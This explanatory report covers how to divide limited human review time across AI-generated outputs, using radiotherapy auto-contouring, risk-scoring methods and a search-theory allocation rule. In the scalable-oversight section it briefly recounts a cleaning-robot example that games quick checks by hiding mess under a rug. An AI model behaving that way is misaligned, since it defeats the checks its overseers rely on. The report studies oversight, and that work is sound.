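# Allocating human review effort by stakes when checking AI-generated outputs

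## The review problem, and radiotherapy as a test case

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system produces before anyone relies on it. For example, a doctor reads an AI-drafted report before signing it, or an engineer reads AI-written code before it goes into a product. Reviewers have limited hours, and AI systems can produce outputs faster than people can read them. The consequences of an error also differ from one output to another. An organisation that cannot check every output with equal care has to choose which ones to review closely. If nobody chooses, how carefully an output is checked depends on its place in the queue and how tired the reviewer is.

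Software companies already feel the shortage. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Bodkin et al. argue that the volume alone threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand.

### What an allocation rule has to weigh

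Any rule for dividing review hours must account for three quantities: the probability that an output contains an error, the harm the error would do if nobody caught it (its stakes), and the detection rate, which is the share of real errors a reviewer finds in a given amount of time. The product of the three is the expected harm that this amount of review prevents.

Suppose a reviewer has one hour to check either of two outputs, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. An error in output A would do 100 units of harm, but it is hard to see and the reviewer would find it only one time in five, so checking A removes 0.1 × 100 × 0.2 = 2 units of expected harm. An error in output B would do only 30 units of harm, but the reviewer would find it nine times in ten, so checking B removes 0.1 × 30 × 0.9 = 2.7 units. Checking B is the better use of the hour, although its stakes are lower. The detection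 rate also rises with review time, and formal allocation models depend largely on how fast it rises.

Finding an error is of little use if the reviewer cannot correct it. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) assembled 720 answers to questions about financial documents and scientific claims, half of them wrong by design, and simulated a review of one answer in five. The first queue ranked answers by how likely each was to be wrong. The second also considered how serious the error would be and how readily the available evidence allowed a correction. Both queues contained almost the same number of wrong answers, but the benchmark's rules could correct about 43 in the first and about 102 in the second.

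Despite that gain, the rival queue left more severity-weighted error unreviewed. It filled up with wrong numbers, which are easy to fix and which the benchmark scores as mild. No human reviewed anything in this experiment and the severity scores are assumptions, so it is weak evidence of how much a real reviewer would gain. It does show that a rule can do well on one of these quantities by doing worse on another.

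Radiotherapy departments have scored the same quantities for years. In failure modes and effects analysis, a method from military and industrial engineering, medical physicists list the ways a treatment can go wrong and rate each from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs, how severe it is, and how likely the existing checks are to miss it. Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026), in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, had nine physicists from different Ontario cancer centres score 63 such failures. The physicists came to agree on severity and occurrence more easily than on detectability, on which they still differed after discussion. Some of that disagreement reflects real differences between the centres, which use different equipment and checks. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise treat successful error detection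 as dependent on the overseer's ability as well as on the error. Still, detectability determines whether an hour of review achieves anything, and it is the quantity experts find hardest to estimate.

### Scalable oversight

AI safety researchers call this shortage the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to supervise AI with limited human effort, including AI that outperforms its supervisors. The two parts of this definition have different origins.

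*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. Its designers would like to train it on how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can spend that long on every training example, so they rely on quicker signals such as visible dirt. The robot can satisfy those by hiding the mess under the rug. The paper proposes making better use of a "limited oversight budget" by combining a few time-consuming evaluations with many quick ones, and is most interested in having the agent request evaluation of the episodes from which it would learn most. This is an allocation problem, but its aim is to improve the system, whereas a reviewer who checks finished outputs is trying to stop particular errors from reaching anyone.

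Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, moved the emphasis from cost to ability, describing the problem as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". They gave people questions that an unreliable AI assistant answered better than they did, and let them interrogate the assistant. On two question sets, people with the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone. Later usage tends to follow this sense. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for instance, weaker but trustworthy overseers supervise stronger systems.

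Allocation matters under either definition. If time is short, someone must decide where to spend it, and if ability is short, hours spent on outputs the reviewer cannot judge are wasted. Most research has nonetheless addressed how to oversee AI, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes in taking up the separate question of when to oversee it. Bodkin and colleagues go further and say they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output, which slightly overstates the gap. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), which includes experiments on data from a machine-learning conference, directs human effort to the factors that matter most to a decision and on which AI predicts human judgement least well. It also warns that AI errors, unlike people's idiosyncratic ones, correlate across cases, so an unreviewed class of outputs may contain the same mistake many times.

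The benefit of good allocation is less clear. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) presents a method that learns where human labels help most. It matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer labels in synthetic experiments, but only up to 4.5% fewer in a real survey of 68 tasks. Those figures concern statistical error. The gain may be much larger where some mistakes harm patients and others are harmless, but testing that requires a field with records of its errors and their consequences.

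### Planning a course of radiotherapy

Radiotherapy comes closer to this than most fields. It treats cancer with radiation beams, usually from several directions, so the dose adds up in the tumour and stays lower elsewhere. The process begins with a planning scan, normally CT, which shows the patient's anatomy as a stack of thin slices.

Someone draws contours on those slices, and the rest of the treatment depends on these outlines. Some contours mark the target. The clinical target volume (CTV) covers the tumour and nearby tissue at high risk of microscopic spread, and the planning target volume (PTV) adds a safety margin for uncertainties such as the patient's position on the day. Other contours mark organs at risk, which are healthy tissues, such as the spinal cord or salivary glands, whose dose must stay under a limit. Planning staff then use software to choose the angles, energies, shapes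 and weights of the beams, trying to find a plan that gives the target the prescribed dose and keeps the organs within their limits. A linear accelerator delivers that plan over many sessions, for example 60 gray (the unit of absorbed dose) in 30 daily sessions.

The planning software treats the contours as correct. If the outline of a salivary gland leaves out part of the gland, the software does not account for that part when limiting dose to the gland. An outline that is too large may result in a plan that gives the tumour less dose than it needs. Every session delivers the same plan, so the error is repeated each time.

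Auto-contouring is the drawing of these outlines by software, after the scan and before the plan. Older systems fit a library of previously outlined patients onto the new scan. Current ones are mostly deep-learning models trained on many labelled scans. They outline organs at risk and, increasingly, some targets. Auto-contouring is attractive because it can save time. An expert can spend four hours or more contouring one head and neck case, according to *Clinically Applicable Segmentation of Head and Neck Anatomy for Radiotherapy* (Nikolov, Blackwell and colleagues, 2021). In *Contouring in transition*, a survey in German-speaking countries, about two thirds of the 163 radiation oncologists and medical physicists who responded said they use AI auto-contouring routinely.

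A person still has to approve the result. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence approved nine products in September 2023 on condition that a healthcare professional review the contours before clinical use. Under the Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024), whoever approves a contour is responsible for it, and reviewers should check each structure on every slice and in three planes.

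The person who reviews the contours has changed with the software. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues, 2026) followed 626 patients through eight English radiotherapy departments. Clinical oncologists reviewed every manually drawn set of organ contours, but they were first reviewers for only 38% of the AI-drawn sets. Dosimetrists, who specialise in dose planning, were first reviewers for 43%, and therapeutic radiographers for most of the rest. First reviewers judged that 15.9% of the AI sets needed no edits and 64.4% needed only minor ones.

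In the same evaluation, the bottleneck moved from contouring to review. AI contouring finished on the day it started, while manual contouring took a median of three days. But review took a median of three days for AI contours, compared with one for manual contours. Both routes took seven days from the scan to the end of review. Departments book review sessions at fixed intervals, and a contour that is ready early waits for the next session. The figures count calendar days, so they do not measure the time anyone spent reviewing.

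Review also introduces errors. *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* cites a risk analysis of one institute's automated contouring and planning tool. The analysis found 290 ways the process could fail, and the largest group was in the steps where staff edit, review and upload contours. One known mechanism is automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output despite their own contrary evidence or better judgement.

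### Measuring how far two contours agree

Studies of auto-contouring compare the software's outline with one that a clinician drew or approved. Three measures recur.

The Dice coefficient is twice the volume that the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes, so 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. If each outline encloses 10 cubic centimetres and they share 9, Dice is 18/20, or 0.9. The same error at the edge lowers Dice less for a large organ than for a small one, because a smaller fraction of the large organ's volume lies near its edge. For example, a 2 mm shift lowers Dice to 0.8 for a cube with 10 mm sides, but only to 0.96 for a cube with 50 mm sides.

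Surface Dice, which Nikolov and colleagues introduced, ignores the interior. It measures the share of the two outlines' combined surface that lies within a set tolerance of the other outline's surface. For example, two outlines might each have 100 square centimetres of surface, with a tolerance of 2 mm. If 92 square centimetres of the software's surface lie within 2 mm of the clinician's, and 88 of the clinician's lie within 2 mm of the software's, surface Dice is 180/200, or 0.9, and roughly a tenth of the outline needs redrawing. Both of the shifted cubes would score 1. Nikolov and colleagues set the tolerance for each organ by measuring how much three experienced oncologists differed from one another, so the measure doesn't penalise software for differences as small as those between experts.

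The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point on one surface to the nearest point on the other. One stray point can dominate that figure, so researchers usually report the 95th percentile of the distances instead. If 96 of 100 evenly spaced points lie within 1 mm of the other outline and four sit on a spur 15 mm away, the maximum is 15 mm, but the 95th percentile is 1 mm or less and doesn't reflect the spur. The Royal College of Radiologists warns that measures that give one score per organ are unlikely to reveal a rare, local error in a large organ, even if it matters clinically.

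Measured values vary widely by structure. *Implementation of deep learning-based auto-segmentation for radiotherapy planning structures* compared unedited software contours with the final versions clinicians approved at two cancer centres. For the brainstem, the median Dice was 0.98 and the median 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance was 1.31 mm. For the optic chiasm, the small crossing of the optic nerves, the medians were 0.47 and 5.35 mm. In such a comparison, an error the reviewer missed counts as agreement.

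None of these measures takes account of where the radiation goes. For that, researchers calculate the dosimetric impact, which is how much a contour error changes the dose to the target or organs. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) describes a reanalysis of a lung cancer trial in which the mean heart dose based on deep-learning outlines of the heart differed by 3 gray from the dose based on the trial's own outlines. By a common standard, a difference under 1 gray is acceptable.

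### What the test case can settle

Radiotherapy therefore combines three features that are rarely found together elsewhere. Professionals are supposed to review every AI output, departments can keep both the unedited and edited versions, and researchers can express the harm from an error as a radiation dose in gray without waiting years for patient outcomes. The data have a weakness, since clinicians disagree about where an organ ends and a manual contour only approximates the true boundary.

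The larger limit is that a contour is easier to inspect than the conclusion of an AI-run experiment or a code change spread over hundreds of files. An expert can see the contour line and the anatomy beneath it at once, and even so the Royal College of Radiologists cautions that smooth edges and a plausible shape make some errors hard to notice. Detection rates from radiotherapy are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well human review works in general.

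Four answers to the allocation problem compete:

- Review every output in full, because rare failures turn up where nobody expects them.
- Review most closely where an uncaught error would do the most harm; the organised form of this is risk-tiered review, which sorts outputs into classes by risk and gives each class a set depth of human checking.
- Review most closely where the system is most likely to be wrong, going by its known weak spots or its own uncertainty.
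- Spend the next hour on something other than reviewers, such as better software, automated checks or training.

The College's guidance asks for some of each, which is workable when a department has enough hours. When it doesn't, the answers differ on cases such as an organ that lies right against the tumour but that the software nearly always draws well. A reviewer who prioritises by the harm an error would do checks that organ first, while one who prioritises by the probability of error starts elsewhere.

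## The case for full review of every output

The simplest way to allocate review effort is to check every output in full. UK radiotherapy works under this rule, at least on paper. Every organ the software outlines must get a full check, whether or not it is beside the tumour or is one the software often draws badly.

One source of the rule is the review condition that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) attached to its approval of nine products. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023) allowed hospitals to use the products for up to three years while their makers gathered more evidence. The committee considered 79 studies, 52 of them conference abstracts. It judged the risk of AI contouring with professional review "likely to be low" because neither the studies nor its clinical experts reported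 any adverse events. That judgement covers the software and the reviewer together. NICE did not compare full review with lighter review, and it listed adverse events among the gaps in the evidence, so the condition is a precaution.

The profession should decide how deep the review goes. The Royal College of Radiologists applies its rule of checking every slice and three planes (cuts across the body, from the side and from the front) as strictly to organs at risk as to targets. Reviewers should begin with the structures that matter most for dose, but they should still check all the others.

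### The arguments for checking everything

The main argument for full review is that it can catch rare failures. When software draws a particular organ badly in most patients, a department will notice during commissioning, the local testing before clinical use. Other failures affect a single patient or a few slices of one scan, and the Royal College of Radiologists calls clinician review "the only method" that can pick them up.

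Arithmetic supports the worry about testing. The College recommends commissioning on at least 20 local cases per clinical protocol. If the software fails badly on one patient in a hundred, the chance that 20 randomly chosen test patients include no such failure is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%. A department would need roughly 300 cases for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Adding unusual patients to the test set, as the College advises, improves the odds only for the kinds of failure that somebody thought of. "The only method" is still too strong for some errors, since a short script can find a missing slice.

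Full review also spares the department from guessing in advance which outputs are safe. A tiered system has to classify each output before anyone has looked at it closely, so it risks mis-tiering, which means placing a high-stakes output in a class that gets light review. Classifications can also go out of date. The College points out that a scanner upgrade may change how images are reconstructed without anyone considering the effect on the contouring software.

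Another argument for full review is responsibility, since a clinician who signs for a contour without looking at it cannot vouch for it. This is a good reason to look, but signing for a contour is not a way of finding errors in it. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on institutions that receive more AI output than they can review, cites the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system without having real control over it. A reviewer with too little time is in that position.

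The argument that full review maintains clinicians' skills is weaker. NICE's experts said that professionals would nearly always make some edits during review, and its committee wanted them to keep up their contouring skills so that they could judge the software's output. But the College treats reviewing and drawing as separate skills and suggests that clinicians may need to draw some cases by hand, which a department could arrange under any review rule.

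### Errors that look right

Much of the case for full review rests on the College's list of common errors, because so many of those errors depend on the individual patient or scan.

| Source of error | Examples |
|---|---|
| Similar density on the scan | The outline takes in the neighbouring trachea, or leaves out gas in the bowel |
| Wrong length | The outline covers only part of the spinal cord, oesophagus or femoral head |
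| Distortion by tumour | A tumour in the chest displaces the oesophagus |
| Implants | An artificial hip or dental metal spoils the image |
| Unusual anatomy | Horseshoe kidney, scoliosis, earlier bowel surgery or hysterectomy |
| Processing faults | Missing slices, holes, disconnected pieces |
| Very small structures | A slight deviation matters in the cochlea or optic nerve |

Some of these errors are the reason for the insistence on three planes. If the outline of the spinal cord stops three centimetres short, every axial slice that has an outline looks correct, because the error is in the slices without one. In a side view, the reviewer can see that the outline ends before the cord does.

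Other errors are hard to see from any angle because they have the smooth edges and plausible shapes that the College warns about. In a hand-drawn contour, an outline that jumps between neighbouring slices can show where someone hurried or was unsure. Software draws wrong boundaries as neatly as right ones, so reviewers can't rely on untidy outlines to find errors. The reviewer also sees the finished line before deciding where the organ ends, which makes anchoring bias (undue influence from the first interpretation a person sees) more likely. For these reasons, a slow check is better than a glance at the overall shape, but even a reviewer who looks at every slice can miss errors.

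### How long review takes

*How long does contouring really take?* (Montague, Roques and colleagues, 2024) found that UK consultants took a median of 85 minutes to contour one case for radical (curative) radiotherapy. Checking AI contours is usually quicker than drawing them by hand. *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring* (Søbstad, Sulen and colleagues, 2025) timed dosimetrists on 12 head and neck organs in 20 patients. Drawing by hand took a median of 55 minutes, while reviewing and correcting the AI contours took 17 minutes, with a range of 7 to 42.

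Editing AI-generated outlines saves the smallest share of time on difficult structures. *Clinical evaluation of the efficacy of limbus artificial intelligence software* timed three clinicians on prostate cases. Editing the bladder outline took 50 seconds, compared with four minutes to draw it. Editing the pelvic lymph node outlines took 15 minutes, compared with about 21 to draw them. Those 15 minutes were half of the 29 spent on the whole case.

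Published correction times vary too much to give a standard figure. In *A clinical evaluation of the performance of five commercial artificial intelligence contouring*, correcting 19 head and neck structures took a mean of 4 to 23 minutes across the five products. In *Validation of clinical acceptability of deep-learning-based automated segmentation of organs-at-risk*, physicians' revisions of head and neck contours averaged 0.7 hours, or about 42 minutes. Some of the lowest figures cannot include a full check. For one of the five products, correcting ten structures in a prostate case took 0.1 minutes. Six seconds may be enough to fix a line, but not to inspect all ten structures on every slice.

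Savings may also shrink in routine work. At Guy's Cancer in London, Dobson, Thomas and Guerrero Urbano compared eleven months of workflow timestamps from before and after AI contouring was introduced. Contouring times fell modestly for prostate cases but did not fall significantly for gynaecological ones, they report in the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO) *Abstract Book PART II* (2026). In its *Approach to evidence generation*, NICE asks departments to record how many contours each reviewer completes per hour, but that figure also rises when reviewers look less carefully.

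Time is shortest in online adaptive radiotherapy. Before each session, the patient lies on the treatment couch for a new scan, software outlines that day's anatomy, a person checks the outlines, and the system makes a new plan. Malygina, Palm and Hecht (2026) analysed 1,366 such sessions for prostate cancer at one German hospital. By the end of the study, it took about 10 minutes to get from the start of the scan to corrected outlines, including the wait for a physician to reach the console. Konrad, Brink and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility and time gain of implementing artificial intelligence-based delineation tools*, found that AI drafts cut outlining time at an MRI-guided machine from 9.8 to 5.3 minutes.

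A slower check here can itself cause an error. The longer the patient waits, the more likely the anatomy is to shift, and a contour that was correct at the time of the scan may no longer fit when the beam comes on. With the faster workflow, Konrad and colleagues had to readapt the plan for a moving target less often.

### When output grows and staff do not

Naito expresses the capacity objection as an inequality in which the number of outputs times the minutes each one needs must not exceed the minutes reviewers have. If reviewing them all would take longer, some outputs go unreviewed or all of them get a less thorough check, even when a rule demands full review.

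Defenders of full review can reasonably answer first that checking contours takes less time than drawing them did. Going by the median times from Søbstad and colleagues, reviewing three sets of organ contours now takes about as long as drawing one set once did. This fits UK experience, where 81% of cancer centres use AI for contouring and 76% of those say it has reduced their workload, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Oncology Census 2025*. The census did not measure how thoroughly the centres check the contours.

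Ordinary growth in patient numbers also does little to undermine full review. According to the census, courses of radiotherapy have recently grown by 4% a year and the number of consultants by 3.6%. If those rates held for ten years, the consultant time available per course would fall by only about 4%. Naito similarly excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff from the argument, because the institution controls the caseload and staffing may keep pace with it.

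Software can quickly increase the number of organs outlined per patient. Reviewing 12 organs in 17 minutes allows 85 seconds for each. If an organ appears on 20 axial slices, that is about four seconds per slice, which leaves no time for the other two planes or for editing. Some of the products NICE approved can outline more than 150 structures, and NICE counts outlining organs that were not routinely contoured before as a possible benefit. A department that goes from 12 organs to 24 without adding reviewer time would have about two seconds per slice.

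Adaptive treatment adds a new set of contours for each session. For example, a department that starts 50 patients a week and has 25 hours for review can spend 30 minutes on each planning set. If it moves five of those weekly patients to adaptive courses of 20 sessions, it will have 100 extra sets a week once the schedule fills, for a total of 150, and the same 25 hours will allow 10 minutes per set. That is close to the time Malygina and colleagues measured for a daily prostate session, so it may be enough for the daily checks. But the original planning contours, on which every patient's treatment depends, would lose two thirds of their review time, even for the 90% of patients who don't receive adaptive treatment.

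### Paying for full review

Defenders reply that a department that cannot review its output properly should get more review time or produce less. The Royal College of Radiologists calls protected review time essential and says departments should write it into job plans. Those hours have to come from other work, and they are hard to protect when clinics are full. In the survey by Montague and colleagues, 56% of consultants had no time in their job plans for reviewing one another's contours. According to the census, the time job plans set aside for teaching, leadership and similar work fell from about eight hours in 2015 to about six in 2025.

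More staff would solve the problem in the imaginary department. Spending the original 30 minutes on each of the 150 sets would take 75 hours a week, 50 more than the department has. At the £65 an hour that NICE used for an experienced radiographer, the extra hours would cost £3,250 a week. Consultants cost more and are scarce. The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that the UK has 17% fewer consultant clinical oncologists than it needs, and 51% of centres had a recruitment freeze in 2025.

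Some centres have instead changed who does the checking. In the ESTRO volume, Barten and colleagues in Amsterdam describe 492 adaptive sessions for gynaecological cancer. A doctor and a physicist supervised every session for the first patient and the first five sessions for each later patient. After that, radiation therapists, who normally operate the machines, ran the sessions themselves and could call for help. Correcting the AI contours was still the slowest step, and the median patient spent 32 minutes in the room. This arrangement eases the shortage of doctors while ensuring that a person still checks every contour. However, the therapists need extra training, and the centre added a later quality check of each session they ran themselves.

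Hiring more reviewers may not be enough where output grows exponentially. In Naito's model, if the review load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overrun by only 2.6 years. Naito therefore favours a cap on what enters review, which slows the growth. A cap would make submissions wait at a journal or patent office, but in radiotherapy it would make patients wait. Only 40% of patients in England whose first treatment was radiotherapy began it within 62 days of referral in 2025, and about half of the heads of UK cancer centres reported in the census that they knew of patients whose condition had worsened because staff shortages delayed their care. The Royal College of Radiologists (2025) wants national funding for auto-contouring partly to shorten such delays, and a strict cap would undo some of that benefit.

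A department could cap adaptive sessions without limiting the number of patients. This also has a drawback, because a patient who misses an adaptive session for lack of a free reviewer is treated on the old plan. In an early test of one adaptive system, Yoon, Lin and colleagues (2020) simulated 15 sessions for five head and neck patients and made some of the new plans from contours that no one had reviewed. Even these plans spared healthy organs more often than the original plans, which no longer matched the patients' anatomy. Fifteen sessions are far too few to show how often an unreviewed contour would go badly wrong, which is what full review is meant to prevent.

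## The case for more review where errors cost more

One proposal is that a department that cannot check everything in full should spend less time on outputs whose errors would do little harm and more on outputs whose errors would do a great deal. Too much radiation to the spinal cord can paralyse a patient, so a mistake in the cord's outline beside a tumour matters far more than a mistake in the outline of a shoulder joint that the beams barely touch. On this view, giving both outlines equal review time is wasteful.

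American negligence law contains a similar principle. Under the Learned Hand formula, named after a federal judge, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin applies the formula to people who oversee AI. Review is a precaution, so the formula may require ten minutes of review for one output and none for another. But the formula covers one precaution at a time, while a reviewer with a fixed number of hours has to divide them among many outputs. Dividing them requires a model of what each additional minute achieves.

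### Deriving the rule

Suppose the outputs fall into classes. A class has n outputs, each with probability p of containing an error, and an error that nobody catches does harm L. If a reviewer spends t minutes on an output that contains an error, the chance of finding the error is

d(t) = D(1 − e^(−kt))

The constant k sets how quickly the reviewer finds errors. At k = 0.5 per minute, the reviewer finds 39% of the findable errors in the first minute and 39% of the remainder in each minute after that. D is the share of all errors the reviewer would find with unlimited time, so if D is 0.5, the reviewer misses half the errors however long the review lasts.

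The curve comes from naval warfare. Koopman (1957) published a theory of how to divide a search for an object at sea between several areas. The theory began as confidential research for the US Navy in the 1940s. Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, derives the curve's exponential shape by assuming that the searcher moves through an area without a set plan. As the search goes on, more of the searcher's path crosses water already covered, so each extra mile adds less.

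A reviewer with T minutes wants to minimise the expected harm that slips through, which is n × p × L × (1 − d(t)) added up over all the classes. The minutes spent, n × t added up over the same classes, cannot exceed T. One more minute on a single output prevents p × L × d′(t) of expected harm, where d′(t) = Dk e^(−kt) is the rate at which detection is still improving. If that product were larger in one class than in another, moving a minute between them would prevent more harm. At the best split, therefore,

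p × L × d′(t) = λ

in every class that gets any time, where λ is the harm prevented by the last minute spent. The number of outputs in a class drops out. It affects how far the budget stretches, but it doesn't change the balance between one output and another.

Solving for t gives

t = (1/k) × ln(p × L × D × k / λ)

A class gets no review if its calculated review time is negative. When two reviewed classes share the same k and D, their review times differ by 1/k times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their expected harms. At k = 0.5, an output with ten times the expected harm should get 4.6 more minutes of review, and one with a hundred times the expected harm should get 9.2 more. Review time rises slowly with stakes because reviewers find fewer errors in each additional minute.

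In search theory, according to Engler, if a search fails and more effort becomes available, the best use of the extra effort produces the same total allocation as planning for all of it from the start. The same is true of the review model, so a reviewer doesn't have to know in advance how much time there will be. The reviewer can begin with the outputs that carry the most expected harm, move to the next class once another minute on the first would reduce expected harm no more than a first minute on the second, and stop when time runs out.

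### A worked example

In this example, reviewers have 200 minutes to check 100 outputs. Ten are high-stakes, with an expected harm (p × L) of 5 units each, and the other 90 are low-stakes, with 0.05 units each. Before any review, the ten high-stakes outputs account for 50 of the 54.5 units of expected harm. The table compares four ways to spend the time when k is 0.5 per minute.

| How the reviewer spends 200 minutes | Minutes per high-stakes output | Minutes per low-stakes output | Harm missed, D = 1 | Harm missed, D = 0.5 |
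|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time | 2 | 2 | 20.0 | 37.3 |
| Best split | 10.3 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 28.7 |
| In proportion to p × L | 18.3 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 29.3 |
| High-stakes outputs only | 20 | 0 | 4.5 | 29.5 |

The best split gives each high-stakes output 9.2 minutes more than each low-stakes one. If each low-stakes output gets t minutes, then 10 × (t + 9.2) + 90 × t = 200, and t is about 1.1. With D = 1, this split cuts the missed harm by 85% compared with equal time. Each of the 100 outputs then has the same remaining expected harm, about 0.03 units. Since 90 of them are low-stakes, most of the remaining harm is in that class.

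The estimates of stakes don't need to be precise. If the reviewer underestimates the harm from high-stakes outputs by a factor of ten, they give those outputs about 6.1 minutes each and the others 1.5. They then miss 4.4 units of harm, which is still less than a quarter of what they would miss by giving every output equal time. Misclassifying a single output is more dangerous, because one high-stakes output reviewed for 1.1 minutes would add as much missed harm as the other 99 outputs combined.

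A ceiling on detection roughly halves the benefit of better allocation. With D = 0.5, the best split of minutes is the same as before, but the reviewer cannot catch 27.25 units of harm however long they look. Better allocation then saves 8.6 units instead of 17.1, and cuts the missed harm by only 23%. Htin describes an extreme case, in which a hospital uses AI to detect tumours because it picks up patterns that people cannot see, and then asks a clinician to verify the result. D is close to zero in that case, so high stakes do not justify spending an hour on the review.

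The conflict with full review is sharpest when time is very short. In this example, the low-stakes outputs get no review until each of the ten high-stakes outputs has had 9.2 minutes, or 92 minutes in total, so a reviewer with only 90 minutes should leave 90 of the 100 outputs unopened. With D = 1, spreading the 90 minutes evenly would miss 34.8 units of harm, while spending them all on the high-stakes outputs would miss 5.1. A defender of full review can reasonably object that the expected harm of 0.05 per low-stakes output is a guess made before anyone looked at those outputs, and that such guesses leave out rare failures. But an even spread would do as well only if the expected harm from the 90 outputs were about 19 times the estimate, or 86 units instead of 4.5.

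### Putting a price on a minute

Some organisations have no fixed budget and can buy more review whenever it is worth the cost. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives when this is true for software that reads figures from financial documents. Review is worth the cost if q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the probability that the software read a field correctly, r is the probability that the field is still wrong after review, c is the cost of a review, and L is the loss from a wrong field.

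Suppose reviewing a field costs £1 and leaves a 1% chance that it is wrong. If an error in that field costs £10, review pays only when the software is less than 89% likely to be right. If an error costs £1,000, review pays whenever that likelihood is below 98.9%. If a document contains both kinds of field, a single confidence cut-off will therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) measures everything in minutes and uses the exponential curve with no ceiling. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, while an error that escapes takes up 600 minutes of someone else's time. Checking saves time overall only if more than 0.85% of the AI's drafts are wrong. Above that level, a worker who knows the true error rate and checks for the best length of time lets through errors in 0.85% of drafts whatever the AI's error rate,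 so a better AI reduces checking time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate.

Higher stakes make review more accurate. If an escaped error lost 6,000 minutes, the same worker would let through about 0.08%. Higher stakes also increase the evidence needed to stop checking. By Lijo's formula, showing with 95% confidence that the AI is good enough to go unchecked takes 352 audited drafts without a failure when an escaped error loses 600 minutes, and about 3,600 when it loses 6,000.

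The value of a reviewer's time also depends on how many tasks are waiting. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who become more selective as the queue grows, because each extra minute of checking delays the tasks behind it. In the notation above, a longer queue raises λ, and the low-stakes class loses review first.

### How detection depends on time

All these results assume that reviewers find more errors when they have more time, and some evidence from patent offices supports this. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotion left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. This supports the assumption that errors found rise with review time, but it doesn't establish that the curve is exponential.

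The logarithmic rule depends on the curve being exponential. Lijo tried curves on which the chance of finding an error in the next minute rises or falls as the search continues, and the rule failed on both. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, had already extended the search problem to other curves because the exponential has drawbacks outside military use. The more general principle still applies wherever each minute of review finds less than the one before: the last minute should prevent the same amount of harm in every reviewed class.

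Contour review may be an exception to diminishing returns, because a reviewer who checks each slice of a scan once, in order, finds errors at a roughly steady rate until the last slice. The best plan would then be to review contours in order of stakes, finishing each before starting the next, with the time spent on each depending on its length.

People may also fail to adjust their effort smoothly. The only test of this prediction in Lijo's paper used an AI reviewer, which checked briefs based on company filings. When Lijo told it that the drafts contained more errors, it checked more, but it switched between checking everything and checking almost nothing. This is not evidence about human reviewers, but a department that wants effort adjusted by degrees would be unwise to leave the amount of checking to each reviewer's judgement.

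Choosing the right cases also takes more than knowing the stakes. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) compared ways of ranking cases for human review when people could review between 5% and 50% of them. One ranking was based on predictions of how the human reader would respond to each case and how much the resulting change of decision would be worth. Another used the same payoffs but ignored what the reader might add. Over 25 pairings of a reader with a task, the first ranking did better at every review budget under one set of payoffs, and at least as well at most budgets under another. Under a third set, chosen as a negative control, it had no consistent advantage. The value of predicting the reader's response therefore depends on the payoffs.

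### Risk scores in radiotherapy

Medical physicists built a version of the idea that review should depend on stakes into their quality programmes long before AI contouring was common. Task Group 100 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine published its method in 2016. *Technical aspects of quality assurance in radiation oncology*, written while the group was still at work, describes the group's aim as allocating resources according to clinical outcome and risk, whereas older programmes concentrated on testing equipment.

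Failure modes and effects analysis multiplies a failure's scores for occurrence, severity and lack of detectability to get its risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000. Rangel and colleagues explain that, by convention, a department treats a failure as high-risk if its number is in the top quarter of the list or its severity is at least 8. When the Ontario physicists scored their 63 failures, stray fragments in the outline of a target ranked highest, with a risk priority number of 180 and a severity of 9.

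Multiplying the scores has a well-known flaw. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* points out that the scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose failure X scores 4 for occurrence and 5 for severity, failure Y scores 2 and 9, and both are equally hard to detect. X ranks higher, by 20 to 18. If the top two severity levels were 12 and 13 instead of 9 and 10, the order of severity would be the same, but Y would rank higher, by 24 to 20.

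Failures of different severity can also get the same overall score. In the Ontario exercise, choosing the wrong version of a plan and knocking part of the machine against the treatment couch both scored 72, although the wrong plan had a severity of 9 and the collision had a severity below 8. The severity threshold is meant to catch such cases, but it catches many. The standard method marked 30 of the 63 failures as high-risk, which gives a department little help in deciding where to start.

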